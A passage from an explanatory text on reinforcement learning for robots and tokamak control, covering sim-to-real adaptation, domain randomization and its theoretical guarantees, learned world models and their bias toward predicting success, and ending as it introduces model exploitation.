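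All these methods depend on real recordings, and engineers mostly record movements that they expect the robot to survive. The box-packing check supports the simulation only along one successful path. Somebody would have to crush a real box to learn how it behaves when the robot crushes it. Boxes are cheap enough for that, but nobody will crush a patient's arm to collect the same data. Recordings are therefore scarcest for falls, collisions and overloads, much as flight-test data were scarcest for stalls.

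### Two minutes of real data

*FADA* (Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the policy instead of the simulator. It divides the policy into two networks. The first, a planner, predicts what the robot's sensors should read over the next six steps, about an eighth of a second, and the second chooses the action that should produce those readings. A heavy load changes the action that a movement requires but usually not the movement itself. So on the real robot, *FADA* freezes the planner and adjusts only the second network, using about two minutes of the robot's own movement.

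Even a clumsy step shows which movement an action produces, so the robot did not have to succeed during those two minutes. One humanoid completed a walk up and down a slope in one of five attempts before the adjustment and in four of five afterwards. Another dragged a laundry basket across a finish line in one of five attempts before the adjustment and in all five afterwards.

The team also tested the method's limit in simulation by loading a humanoid with increasing weight. The original training had covered at most 6 extra kilograms. The adjustment worked well up to 15 kilograms and fairly well at 20. When the robot fell during data collection, the team kept the data from before the fall and restarted the robot until they had two minutes of data. At 30 kilograms, the robot fell so soon that the network learned too little from these fragments. Collecting the same data on a real robot would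 have caused repeated falls, most of them at the heaviest load, where the data helped least.

### DeepMind's tokamak controller

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas of charged particles hot enough for nuclear fusion. If the controller loses control of the plasma, it can cause a disruption, a sudden collapse that may put violent forces on the machine. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 runs in one campaign on EXL-50U, a Chinese tokamak, ended in a disruption. In most of those 95 runs, the plasma had drifted up or down out of control.

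Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network to run the magnets of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network reads 92 magnetic and electrical signals and sets the voltage of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. An untrained network would have repeatedly lost control of the plasma, so the team trained it in simulation.

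Their simulator computed the currents in the coils and the vessel, and found the plasma's shape from the balance between its pressure and the magnetic force. It did not model how heat and current spread through the plasma, and instead used two adjustable numbers, one for the pressure and one for how strongly the current concentrates at the center. The team used past experiments to find plausible ranges for these numbers and for the plasma's electrical resistance, and drew new values at random for each simulated run. They also took the delays of the sensors and power supplies from recordings. Training usually took one to three days with 5,000 simulators in parallel, far longer than for a walking robot, because simulating each step of the plasma takes so much computing.

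The team knew that the simulator was poor in some regions and trained the policy to stay out of them, which they called "learned-region avoidance". They reduced the reward when the policy approached such a region, or stopped the run with a large penalty. For example, TCV's power supplies can get stuck and deliver nothing for a while when a coil current changes direction. The team penalized currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage and cross zero quickly. They used the same method to enforce operating limits such as the maximum coil current.

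The discount factor was 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, or one hundredth of a second. A penalty 50 milliseconds ahead counted for less than 1% of its value. This short horizon was enough because problems in a plasma follow their causes almost at once. In the least stable shape the team tested, a small vertical displacement would nearly triple in under a millisecond without control. The same discount factor would give very little weight to a danger that builds over several seconds, such as a part that slowly overheats.

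On the real machine, a conventional controller created each plasma and then handed control to the network, which worked without further tuning. In the first full test, the network kept the plasma's outline within 0.75 centimeters of the target on average, better than the team's goal of 2 centimeters. It also kept control when the plasma was heated externally, and in another experiment it held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full planned fifth of a second.

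Because the network was trained in simulation, its early failures did not happen on TCV. But the parameter ranges, delays and starting conditions came from earlier experiments, which had put the machine at risk under other controllers. Degrave and colleagues also considered learning from TCV's archived data without a simulator, but pointed out that there may be no data for a new plasma shape. They do not guarantee that their controllers avoid disruptions, and they call for a protective layer, such as a simpler fallback controller, on any tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions.

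Later work improved the method and found some of its limits. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) made the controllers more accurate and quicker to train, and tested them on TCV. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) moved to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. In the first DIII-D simulations, the plasma had no external heating and cooled during each run. The resulting controller transferred well by most measures. However, because the simulations had left out heating, a real plasma with more heating than the reference case stayed centered but its outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall, reducing the gap that protects the wall. For the next version, the researchers kept the temperature constant within each simulated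 run and varied it between runs. With that version, changes in heating did not visibly shift the plasma's center.

Xing and colleagues rebuilt their simulator from recorded runs of EXL-50U, updating its equations every 10 milliseconds of the recording. At first its output did not match the recordings, and in one case the simulated plasma swung widely or escaped, although the real plasma had stayed within bounds. The team matched that run by multiplying the simulated position signal by 2.3 and adding noise. Another run needed a factor of 2.6, so a factor that corrects the simulator for one run may not work for the next.

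The trained controller then took over the real device for a set period in each of more than ten runs and held the plasma steady throughout. It typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 millimeters of the target, about as accurately as the existing controller, and used less coil power. The simulator was good enough to produce a working controller, but there were too few tests to show whether that controller would reduce the machine's disruptions.

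## Domain randomization: training across many simulated worlds

Even after engineers have fitted a simulator to a machine, some of its parameters remain uncertain. They may know that a floor's friction coefficient lies between 0.4 and 0.8, but not what it will be when the robot walks on it. *Domain randomization* means training one policy across many versions of a simulator, with the uncertain parameters drawn at random. The TCV team did this when it drew new plasma parameters for each simulated run. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as making the range of versions broad enough to include the real world as a special case.

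### The algorithm

1. Engineers calibrate the simulator as well as they can.
2. They list the parameters they are still unsure about, such as friction, mass, motor strength, delay or lighting, and choose a range for each.
3. At the start of each simulated run, the program draws a value for every parameter and usually keeps it for the whole run. It does not show these values to the policy.
4. A learning algorithm improves the policy using runs from many such worlds.
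5. Engineers put the finished policy on the real machine, often without further training.

If ξ is one list of parameter values and ν is the distribution they come from, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_{ξ∼ν}[J_ξ(π)]

where J_ξ(π) is the expected reward in the world with parameters ξ.

Because this is an average, the policy can do very badly in a few worlds. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for taking a corner quickly and 8 for taking it slowly, and loses 20 if it falls. If the fast turn works in 19 of 20 simulated worlds and causes a fall in the slipperiest one, it averages 8.5 points, so training favors it. If the real floor is as slippery as that one, the robot falls at every corner. A safety budget applied to the average has the same weakness, which *SPiDR* (2025) addresses with an added penalty.

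### From noisy sensors to a robot hand

In the early 1990s, many roboticists distrusted simulators. Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding random noise to the simulator would help controllers work on real robots. They repeatedly copied and varied the best-scoring neural networks to breed controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimeters across.

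They evolved networks with no simulated noise, with the amount measured on the real robot, and with twice that amount. They then ran the networks on the real robot and rated out of 10 how closely its behavior matched the simulation. Each score is an average over five networks.

| Simulated noise | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

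The scores are subjective and the samples are small, but individual failures show why the amount of noise mattered. One network bred without noise circled the simulated room forever by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted and hit objects on the side whose sensors the network did not use. A network bred with double noise drove toward the light only when noise pushed both of its light sensors over a threshold. On the real robot, which had less noise, it mostly jittered from side to side.

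This noise changed from moment to moment, but the model of the robot stayed fixed. In 1997, Jakobi came close to modern domain randomization by proposing to also vary, between trials, any feature of the simulator that a controller should not rely on.

Neural networks that learn from camera images revived the idea. In 2016, Sadeghi and Levine trained a drone to fly by camera using only artificial images with heavily randomized rendering. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues randomized textures, lighting and camera settings so that a robot could grasp objects it had seen only in simulation. Peng and colleagues extended the method to the robot's physics in 2018. The same year, OpenAI randomized both physics and appearance to train a humanlike robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation.

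### Working out which world it is in

Different worlds can require different actions in the same situation. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proves that this causes an unavoidable loss for a policy that reacts only to its current observation. Suppose action a₁ is better than a₂ by δ points in one world and worse by δ points in another. A policy that chooses a₁ with probability p loses (1−p)δ points in the first world and pδ in the second. The larger of these losses is at least δ/2 for any p, and more training cannot bring it below that. Han and Feng note that safety has the same problem when the safe action differs between worlds.

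A policy with memory can do better. OpenAI's robot hand used a recurrent neural network, which carries numbers from one moment to the next and updates them with each observation. If a walking robot with such a network slips farther than usual on its first step, the stored numbers change and the network can shorten the next steps. The policy can learn this response without anyone programming it, because friction stays the same throughout a run and using early evidence about it earns more reward later.

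In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that training across varied worlds encourages a policy to adjust to the world it is in. With enough worlds, a network of limited size cannot memorize a separate solution for each, so it has to learn a general way of adjusting. They report clear signs of such adjustment in their trained policy.

Lee adds that memory helps only if recent observations contain the relevant information. A robot standing still learns little about the friction of an unfamiliar floor. It has to push against the floor, so some exploration still happens after deployment.

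### Widening the ranges automatically

OpenAI had to tune the randomization ranges manually for its 2018 block-turning robot hand, going back and forth between the simulator and the real robot. Akkaya and colleagues automated the tuning when they trained a similar hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube.

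Their method, *automatic domain randomization*, starts with a single simulated world based on measurements of the real hand, so every parameter's range has zero width. From time to time, the program sets one parameter to an edge of its range, draws the others as usual and records how many moves the policy completes. After enough of these runs, it averages the results and moves that edge outward by a fixed step if the average is above an upper threshold, or inward if it is below a lower threshold. The policy therefore learns an easy version of the task first and trains in harder worlds as it improves.

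Over several months, the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice, more than any real hand could have supplied. The team had to redesign parts of its real hand because components broke and tendons wore out.

This procedure measures how much variation the policy can handle, but not how much it will encounter on the real hand. A range may stop growing before it includes the real value, and the program cannot detect this because it uses no data from the real hand. The thresholds also apply to average performance, so a range can widen while the policy still drops the cube in some runs. The policy lost 20 points for a drop and earned 5 for each completed move, so four moves made up for one drop. That penalty would be far too lenient for a machine that handled something irreplaceable.

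### How wide the ranges should be

A policy that has to work in very different worlds tends to be cautious in all of them. On a bend with a radius of one meter, a robot can move at about 2.4 meters per second before its feet slide if the friction coefficient is 0.6, but only about 2.0 if it is 0.4. If the policy cannot tell which floor the robot is on, it has to keep the speed below 2.0, almost a fifth slower than the robot could go on the better floor. A policy with memory can recover some of this loss by speeding up after a few steps without slipping.

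Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, compared three sets of ranges for TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 centimeters tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. They trained the policies in one simulator and tested them in another, with parameters matched to the real robot.

| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
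| Mass of each part, relative to normal | 80–120% | 60–140% | 40–160% |
| Motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Maximum delay | 5 ms | 10 ms | 15 ms |
| Error in forward speed | 0.3452 m/s | 0.2013 m/s | 0.2651 m/s |

The middle setting was the most accurate. Cha and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of very wide ranges to conservative behavior. The narrow ranges did worst, probably because the policy relied on details of the first simulator that the second did not share. Errors in sideways movement and turning hardly varied between settings, so the best width can depend on the movement as well as the robot.

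Lee advises measuring the important properties first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. The random values should also be plausible in combination. For example, a heavier simulated leg should usually be harder to swing.

Randomizing training images can greatly improve a robot's success rate in simulation. In *VLK*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to walk to objects using images rendered from scans of real rooms, then tested it in simulation with varied lighting and camera positions. It succeeded 41% of the time with no randomization in training, 48% with randomized cameras, 87% with randomized lighting and 90% with both. The test used the same kinds of variation as the randomized training, so it favored the randomized policies. On the real robot, the system trained with both reached its target in 39 of 40 walking trials, but Wang and colleagues report no real trials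 without randomization, so the real-world benefit of randomization is unknown.

Jin and colleagues ran more than 10,000 real trials with robot arms and found instead that varying the table height and camera position helped more than varying lighting and background textures. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because an arm has to judge distances precisely to grasp something, while a walking robot mainly has to recognize its target and head toward it.

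Jin and colleagues also got better results by drawing new values for every image instead of once per run, which they think made the policy focus more on the relevant objects. That would be a poor choice for a property such as the robot's weight, because the policy couldn't use its memory to infer a weight that changed at every step.

Wider ranges cannot help with an effect that the simulator has no parameter for. Cha and colleagues showed this by adding springs, which no training run had included, to the joints of the simulated humanoid. Of three policies trained with ordinary randomization, two collapsed and the third made no forward progress. On the real robot, with heavier feet and a soft gym mat underneath, all the policies trained this way fell.

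The team had more success with randomly generated neural networks that pushed on the simulated joints differently in each run. Policies trained against these pushes kept walking with the springs, though at less than half the commanded speed, and all crossed the real mat. The pushes covered a broader class of errors than the simulator's own parameters could produce, without imitating springs or mats specifically. They would not help with a danger absent from every version of the simulator, such as a staircase.

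### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, asked how much worse a randomized policy can do than the best policy for the real world. They treat the simulator as a set of M worlds and assume that one of them is exactly the real world, though nobody knows which. They also assume that training finds the best possible policy with memory for a world drawn at random, with every world equally likely. The policy then runs in the real world for H steps and earns at most one point per step. The sim-to-real gap is

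Gap(π) = V*_real − V^π_real

where V*_real is the expected total reward of the best policy for the real world, and V^π_real is that of the randomized policy. The largest possible gap is H, which would mean losing everything.

The proof starts with a simpler policy that experiments until it is fairly sure which world it is in, then acts accordingly. Suppose this policy loses at most C points in any of the M worlds. The randomized policy has the lowest average loss of any policy, so its average loss is also at most C. Its losses across all M worlds therefore add up to at most M·C. Since no loss can be negative, its loss in the real world is also at most M·C, and it reaches that bound only if it loses nothing in the other worlds.

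Chen and colleagues then work out how small C can be:

- If any two worlds differ noticeably in the result of at least one action, the policy can identify the real one fairly quickly. The gap then grows only about as fast as (log H)³.
- If some worlds are nearly alike, the gap is at most of the order of D√(M³H log(MH)), where D measures how long it can take to get from one state to another.
- If there are infinitely many worlds, as when friction can take any value in a range, the gap still grows roughly as √H. However, the bound is divided by the probability that a random draw lands close to the real world, and the policy's results must not change abruptly between neighboring worlds.

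Ignoring the logarithm, the total loss grows as √H, so a run 100 times as long has only 10 times the total loss, and the loss per step falls by a factor of 10. Chen and colleagues also prove that when worlds can be nearly alike, no policy can avoid a gap on the order of √H in the worst case.

The bound for infinitely many worlds gives another reason to avoid needlessly wide ranges. If engineers double the ranges of ten independent parameters, a random draw is about 1,000 times less likely to land near the real world, and the main part of the bound grows by the same factor.

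These results do not fully match practice. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that the known bounds require a finite number of actions, whereas most robot controllers choose from a continuous range. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) criticizes how steeply the bound rises with the number of worlds, and attributes this partly to ignoring data that engineers already have. It instead studies fitting the distribution of worlds to recordings of the real system. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), this method has now been proven statistically consistent, meaning roughly that it converges on the right answer as the data grow.

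The most important assumption for safety is that, in each of the worlds, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. Chen and colleagues consider this natural and give the example of a robot arm, which can return to an earlier position in a fixed time. Under this assumption, the policy can experiment because it can recover from any mistake. It loses only the reward it misses while getting back, and D limits how long that takes on average.

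### Two doors

Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to H. In their example, the agent chooses once among M actions, only one of which leads to a reward. In the simplest case, it chooses between two doors.

A robot stands in front of two doors. One leads to a room where it earns one point per step for the rest of the run, and the other leads to a pit where it earns nothing and can never climb out. The pit is behind the right door in simulated world A and the left door in simulated world B. The worlds are otherwise identical, so the robot can't tell which one it is in before choosing a door.

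The real world is either A or B, so the simulator is as good as it could be. The robot can practice a billion times in both worlds and learn exactly what each door does, but it still has to guess which one is real. In a run of 1,000 steps, the right policy for the real world would earn about 1,000 points, while a coin flip earns about 500 on average. In a run of 10,000 steps, the gap grows to 5,000. With ten doors and only one good room, the robot would lose 90% of the possible reward on average.

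Memory does not help here. The robot knows for certain which world it is in as soon as it opens a door, but if it has fallen into the pit, it can no longer use that knowledge.

The result would change if the pit had a ladder that let the robot climb out and return to the doors in 20 steps. Half the time, the robot chooses correctly and loses nothing. The other half, it loses about 20 steps, remembers what happened and takes the other door. Its average loss is about 10 points, whether the run lasts 1,000 steps or 10,000.

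The robot might also be able to leave both doors closed. If it earns 0.3 points per step outside, it collects 300 points in 1,000 steps, which is less than the 500 it can expect from guessing. Training on the average therefore teaches it to risk the pit. If the designer adds a penalty of 1,000 points for falling in, guessing averages zero, so the robot learns to stay outside. Randomization can therefore produce a cautious policy, but only if the penalty accurately reflects the harm and the robot has a safe alternative.

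Plaut and colleagues' "Heaven or Hell" problem has the same structure, except that their agent doesn't know at first what its actions can lead to. The two-door robot knows everything about both possible worlds except which one it is in. It has to find that out in the real world before it opens a door, for example from a sensor that can detect the pit or a person who knows where it is. If the simulated worlds include such a source of information, training can teach the robot to consult it first.

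A randomized policy can learn to avoid many permanent dangers, such as a cliff that is in the same place in every simulated world or that the robot can always see in time. The hard cases are those in which an action is safe in some worlds and fatal in others, and the robot cannot find out which until it has acted, as when it steps onto a floor that may not hold its weight.

Chen and colleagues' guarantee excludes cases where the robot can be wrecked. No policy can return a wrecked robot to working order, so D and the bounds on the gap are infinite.

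## Learned world models and training by imagination

Domain randomization varies a simulator's parameters, but people still have to write its equations. A world model instead learns from recordings to predict how an environment responds to actions. Developers can train a policy on these predictions or use them to choose actions on a real machine. How much danger this removes depends on how developers obtain the recordings and whether they include failures.

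### Building and using a world model

For a robot with a camera, the usual process has four steps.

1. The robot acts, under its own policy or a person's control, and the system stores every image x, action a and reward r.
2. An encoder network h compresses each image. A picture of 640 by 360 pixels contains about 690,000 numbers, and the encoder reduces it to a much shorter list, the *latent state* z = h(x).
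3. A dynamics network d learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action, and another network learns to predict the reward.
4. The policy practices on these predictions. It chooses an action, the model predicts the next latent state and reward, the policy chooses again, and so on.

In step 3, training reduces the prediction error

Σ |d(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}|²

where z_{t+1} is the encoding of the image that really came next. An encoder that turned every image into zeros would make this error vanish, so designers add a second requirement. For example, the latent state must also contain enough information to predict the reward or redraw the image.

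Imagined rollouts are often short. After H steps, a value network estimates all the reward still to come, and the policy learns to maximize

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_(H−1) + γ^H V(ẑ_H)

where the hats mark predictions. Short rollouts limit the damage from errors, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If every step adds an error e and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the total is about 16e after 10 steps and about 1,160e after 50.

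### Alternating with real practice

Danijar Hafner led the development of Dreamer, a series of agents that originally alternated between real and imagined practice. The agent acted in the real environment for a while, and the new recordings improved the model. The policy then trained on imagined rollouts and returned to the real environment to collect more recordings.

The third version learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig for materials and make tools. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that it was the first algorithm to do so from scratch without human data. Every agent the team trained found diamonds within 100 million steps in the game, or about 1,400 hours of play.

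Physical robots can learn simple skills quickly with a learned world model. *DayDreamer* (Wu et al., 2022) ran Dreamer on four real robots without a simulator. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in one hour, and nobody had to reset it.

Imagined practice greatly reduces the amount of real practice needed, but real practice still starts with an untrained policy. The model can predict falls well only after the recordings include some. An hour of stumbling is acceptable for a small robot, but it would be unacceptable to let a car learn this way in traffic.

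### Learning only from recordings

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 without any practice in the real environment, partly because robots are often unsafe before they are fully trained. They used 2,541 hours of Minecraft played by paid contractors, with every mouse and keyboard action recorded. The agent did not play the game itself until the final test.

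Dreamer 4's world model has about 2 billion parameters. One network compresses the images, and another predicts the next compressed image from the actions and up to 9.6 seconds of history. The second network starts each prediction from random noise and refines it in four passes, which is fast enough to produce 21 images a second on a single processor.

The world model first learns to predict the recorded videos. The team then adds a policy that imitates the players on 20 tasks and a network that predicts when a task succeeds. Finally, the team freezes the world model and improves the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, each starting from a recorded moment. A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitated behavior.

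The discount factor is 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play. A skilled player needs about 24,000 actions to reach a diamond, so the agent gets each task from a fixed sequence of prompts.

In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model and trained only to imitate human players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The Dreamer 4 team's own imitation policy did better after its imagined practice than before.

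Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the world model. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The model still made errors that would matter in a dangerous setting. Items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves, and because the model has no memory beyond 9.6 seconds, a pit that stays out of view for longer may be gone when the player looks back.

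The learning rule also needs care, because the policy update depends only on whether an imagined outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much. This is meant to make the agent give equal attention to tasks with different rewards, but it also means that a disaster counts no more in the update than a slightly disappointing outcome. The value estimates still reflect the size of the disaster.

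This approach adds no real danger during training, because all the recordings already exist. The danger comes at the first real use. For Dreamer 4, that was the 1,000 test games, and about 993 ended without a diamond, which harmed no one. A robot trained the same way would first encounter its model's errors while moving a real arm or driving a real car.

### Planning during real operation

Dreamer's policy stays fixed once training ends. Another option is to keep the world model running on the real machine and use it to compare actions before taking them. Control engineers call this *model predictive control*.

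*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes an efficient way to plan with a learned world model. At every step, a trained policy proposes five short sequences of actions. The world model predicts the results three steps ahead, and the program adjusts each sequence to raise its predicted score. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then makes a new plan from what its sensors show. This takes 15 model evaluations per step, compared with 9,216 for a standard planner that samples hundreds of sequences.

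Frequent replanning limits how much errors build up, because every plan starts from a real observation. But the robot immediately acts on the model's predictions, including predictions for actions unlike any in the recordings. The planner also picks the highest-scoring sequence, so it favors actions whose value the model overestimates. Spieler and Behnke reduce this problem by lowering a sequence's score when several value estimates disagree. A three-step plan also relies on the value network to estimate everything after the third step, so the robot avoids a cliff ten steps away only if the network assigns a low value to the states leading to it.

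Planning with a learned model can work on real robots in unfamiliar places. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) used one to control robot arms in two labs without further training there. The arms picked up and placed one kind of object in 80% of attempts and another in 65%. But planning took about 16 seconds per action, according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), and about 4 minutes with a comparable model that generated full images. That delay is workable for a robot arm, but a car at 50 kilometers per hour travels about 220 meters in 16 seconds.

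### Large world models for robots and cars

The largest world models generate whole scenes. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* turns text and images into photorealistic worlds that a user can explore and change in real time. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo presented a driving model adapted from the previous version, Genie 3. It generates both camera images and laser distance readings (lidar) (崔, 2026, *热点回应丨高质量世界模型需“理解”环境*, Science and Technology Daily, China). World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) works with text, images, video and 3D scenes, and can be used to turn videos of real places into simulations for robots.

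Some models predict three-dimensional shapes instead of flat images. In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues combine the views of five cameras into a cloud of colored points, compress it into a coarse 3D grid and predict how the grid changes. They trained policies for folding cloth, inserting a plug and pushing a block entirely on data from the model, then ran them on a real two-armed robot. They warn users of their online demo that the cloth will look strange if the arms move to places not covered by the training data.

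Training inside a world model can improve a real robot's performance. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) started with a policy that imitated demonstrations and improved it by reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model. The policy's average success rate on four real tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. The largest gain was on a task with a cup, from 33.3% to 83.3%.

### Comparing predictions with real robots

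The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that a model used as a training environment needs reliability tests that an ordinary video predictor may not need, because a convincing video can still show the wrong outcome.

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests world models on 335 recordings of two kinds of robot and of human hands. The tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each model receives the first image and the full list of recorded actions, then predicts the rest of the video, which the benchmark compares with what really happened. The recordings made by human operators last about two minutes each, and about 40% of the attempts in them failed, so a model that always predicts success does badly.

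The benchmark gives scores out of 100, and the overall score averages three of them. One checks whether each attempt ends in the right physical state, such as a closed drawer. The others compare the positions and appearance of the arm and the objects. Five models made predictions for AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot:

| Model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, whole recording | Physical outcome, first 30 seconds | Physical outcome, whole recording |
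|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 55.6 | 42.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 51.2 | 38.3 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 72.5 | 60.3 |

Cosmos 3, from NVIDIA, had the second-best overall score in the first 30 seconds but the worst over the whole recording, so people who rely on a short test can choose the wrong model for long rollouts. GE-Sim 2.0 led throughout, but it had already trained on an earlier AgiBot robot, and its lead shrank on a different make of robot.

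All the models predicted the arm better than the object it was handling. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm's position and 45.4 for the object's. IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. The actions largely determine where the arm goes, while the object's movement depends on exactly where the fingers touch it, how hard they press and how slippery it is.

In one recording, the real gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the predicted video showed it picking the fruit up. In another, the predicted arm moved almost correctly but left open a drawer that the real robot had closed. A policy training in such a model could earn a reward for a grasp that would miss in the real world, and training would then not correct the error.

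### Why the models predict success

Most robot recordings are demonstrations, and people usually keep the ones that worked. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes existing datasets as heavily biased toward success, with few failures or contacts in the wrong place.

Suppose 95% of recorded grasps succeed, and the model does not distinguish a well-centered grasp from one a centimeter off. Its most accurate prediction is a 95% chance of success for both. If off-center grasps succeed only 20% of the time in the real world, a policy that practices them in the model will earn the reward almost five times as often as it should.

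The model may also learn to ignore the action. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models Dream of Success* that a model can fit recordings with only one action for each situation without learning what a different action would have done. If the cup in the recordings always rises after a gripper comes near it, the model can predict the rise from the gripper's position alone.

In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by comparing five models with a trivial predictor that repeats the first image. The test included many failed grasps, in which the gripper pushed, tilted or dropped the object. The best model's error in predicting the object's motion was only 10.4% lower than the trivial predictor's, and two models had larger errors than the trivial predictor. Besides the shortage of failures, Zhao and colleagues note that the contact between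 gripper and object fills only a small part of each image, so ordinary training gives it little weight.

Dreamer 4 guards against this bias. Its policy learns to imitate successful sequences, but its dynamics model trains on sequences drawn from all the recordings, to avoid what the paper calls "optimistic generations".

### Adding failures to the data

Failures are easy to produce when a robot is handling cups. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations, changed some of the actions, for instance by opening the gripper too early, and ran the altered versions to see what happened. The model could then compare a success and a failure from the same starting point.

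Before this training, their model for simulated tasks rated 80% of 484 failed attempts as likely successes. Afterwards, four separately trained versions each rated between 30% and 43% of them as likely successes. Training on an equal number of failures from the robot's own policy helped much less. On a real arm, the predicted video looked more like success than failure for 27 of 30 failed attempts before the training and for 10 of 30 afterwards.

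However, the share of successful attempts on the simulated tasks that the model rated as likely failures also rose, from 31% to 38%. In another set of tasks, the model rated 99% of successes as likely failures. It rated only 2.5% of failures as likely successes, but only because it gave almost everything a low rating. A policy could learn nothing useful from that model, so testers have to check both kinds of error.

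Zhao and colleagues produced failed grasps in a conventional simulator, which also records exactly where the object went. They generated about 62,000 attempts by shifting, tilting or mistiming successful grasps, and weighted the areas of contact more heavily in training. This reduced one Cosmos 3 model's error in predicting object motion by 28%, but the error was still only about 31% lower than if the model had simply predicted that nothing moves.

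Failures that almost succeed may be the most useful ones for training a world model. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a video model, adds near-successes to the video model's training recordings because they force the model to learn small differences and because real policies often fail that way. *WorldGuide* (2026) collects similar failures from partly trained policies.

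Better data may not solve the whole problem. Duan and colleagues trained the models for the AgiBot test on new recordings in which about 20% of the attempts failed or were flawed, and the models still often predicted the wrong outcome.

### Accidents are the rarest recordings

Researchers can record thousands of missed robot grasps, but they can't collect car crashes on that scale. Crashes are rare, nobody can safely stage them in large numbers, and the drivers who record training data usually brake in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, explains that the dangerous situations in such recordings all end safely.

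The team gave two existing driving models, Vista and GEM, images from 100 real crashes, taken half a second before the collision. Vista's video showed a crash in 9% of cases and GEM's in 12%. In the others, the car with the camera often slowed down even though its prescribed path didn't include slowing, or the other vehicle matched its speed so that the gap never closed. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

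A new model trained on videos of ordinary driving and real accidents showed the crash in 86% of cases. It also showed a crash in 8% of ordinary clips from the same video collection, compared with 2% for the older models.

The difference affected braking decisions. The researchers drove a van toward a pedestrian dummy on a cart and tested at several moments whether a planner using each model would brake or continue. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the planner chose to brake every time with the new model but only 30% of the time with Vista. Before the crossing, it chose to brake unnecessarily in 10% of cases with the new model and never with Vista. There were only six trials, all at low speed, but they show how a planner can judge it safe to continue because its model rarely predicts crashes.

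A policy can fail to learn to avoid a crash even when the world model is accurate. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning could teach emergency reactions to a driving policy that had learned by imitation. The policy made 32 attempts at each of 300 scenes with an obstacle edited into the road. Training would have reinforced a safe response in only 1.3% of the scenes, because the policy almost never produced one. The researchers therefore constructed safe trajectories for it to imitate.

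Developers who lack accident recordings can generate bad driving in a conventional simulator. *ReSim* (2025) did this by choosing steering and speed at random, then combined the results with real driving videos. The realism of the learned model's crashes then depends partly on how well the simulator computes crashes. The Wisconsin team could use real crashes because dashcams had already recorded thousands of accidents, but no such archive exists for a new surgical robot.

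## How policies exploit errors in simulators and world models

A policy can earn a high score in a model by doing the task well or by reaching situations where the model's errors favor it, and training rewards both equally. Researchers call it *model exploitation* when a policy scores well in a model because of the model's errors but does badly in reality. This happens in both simulators and learned world models.

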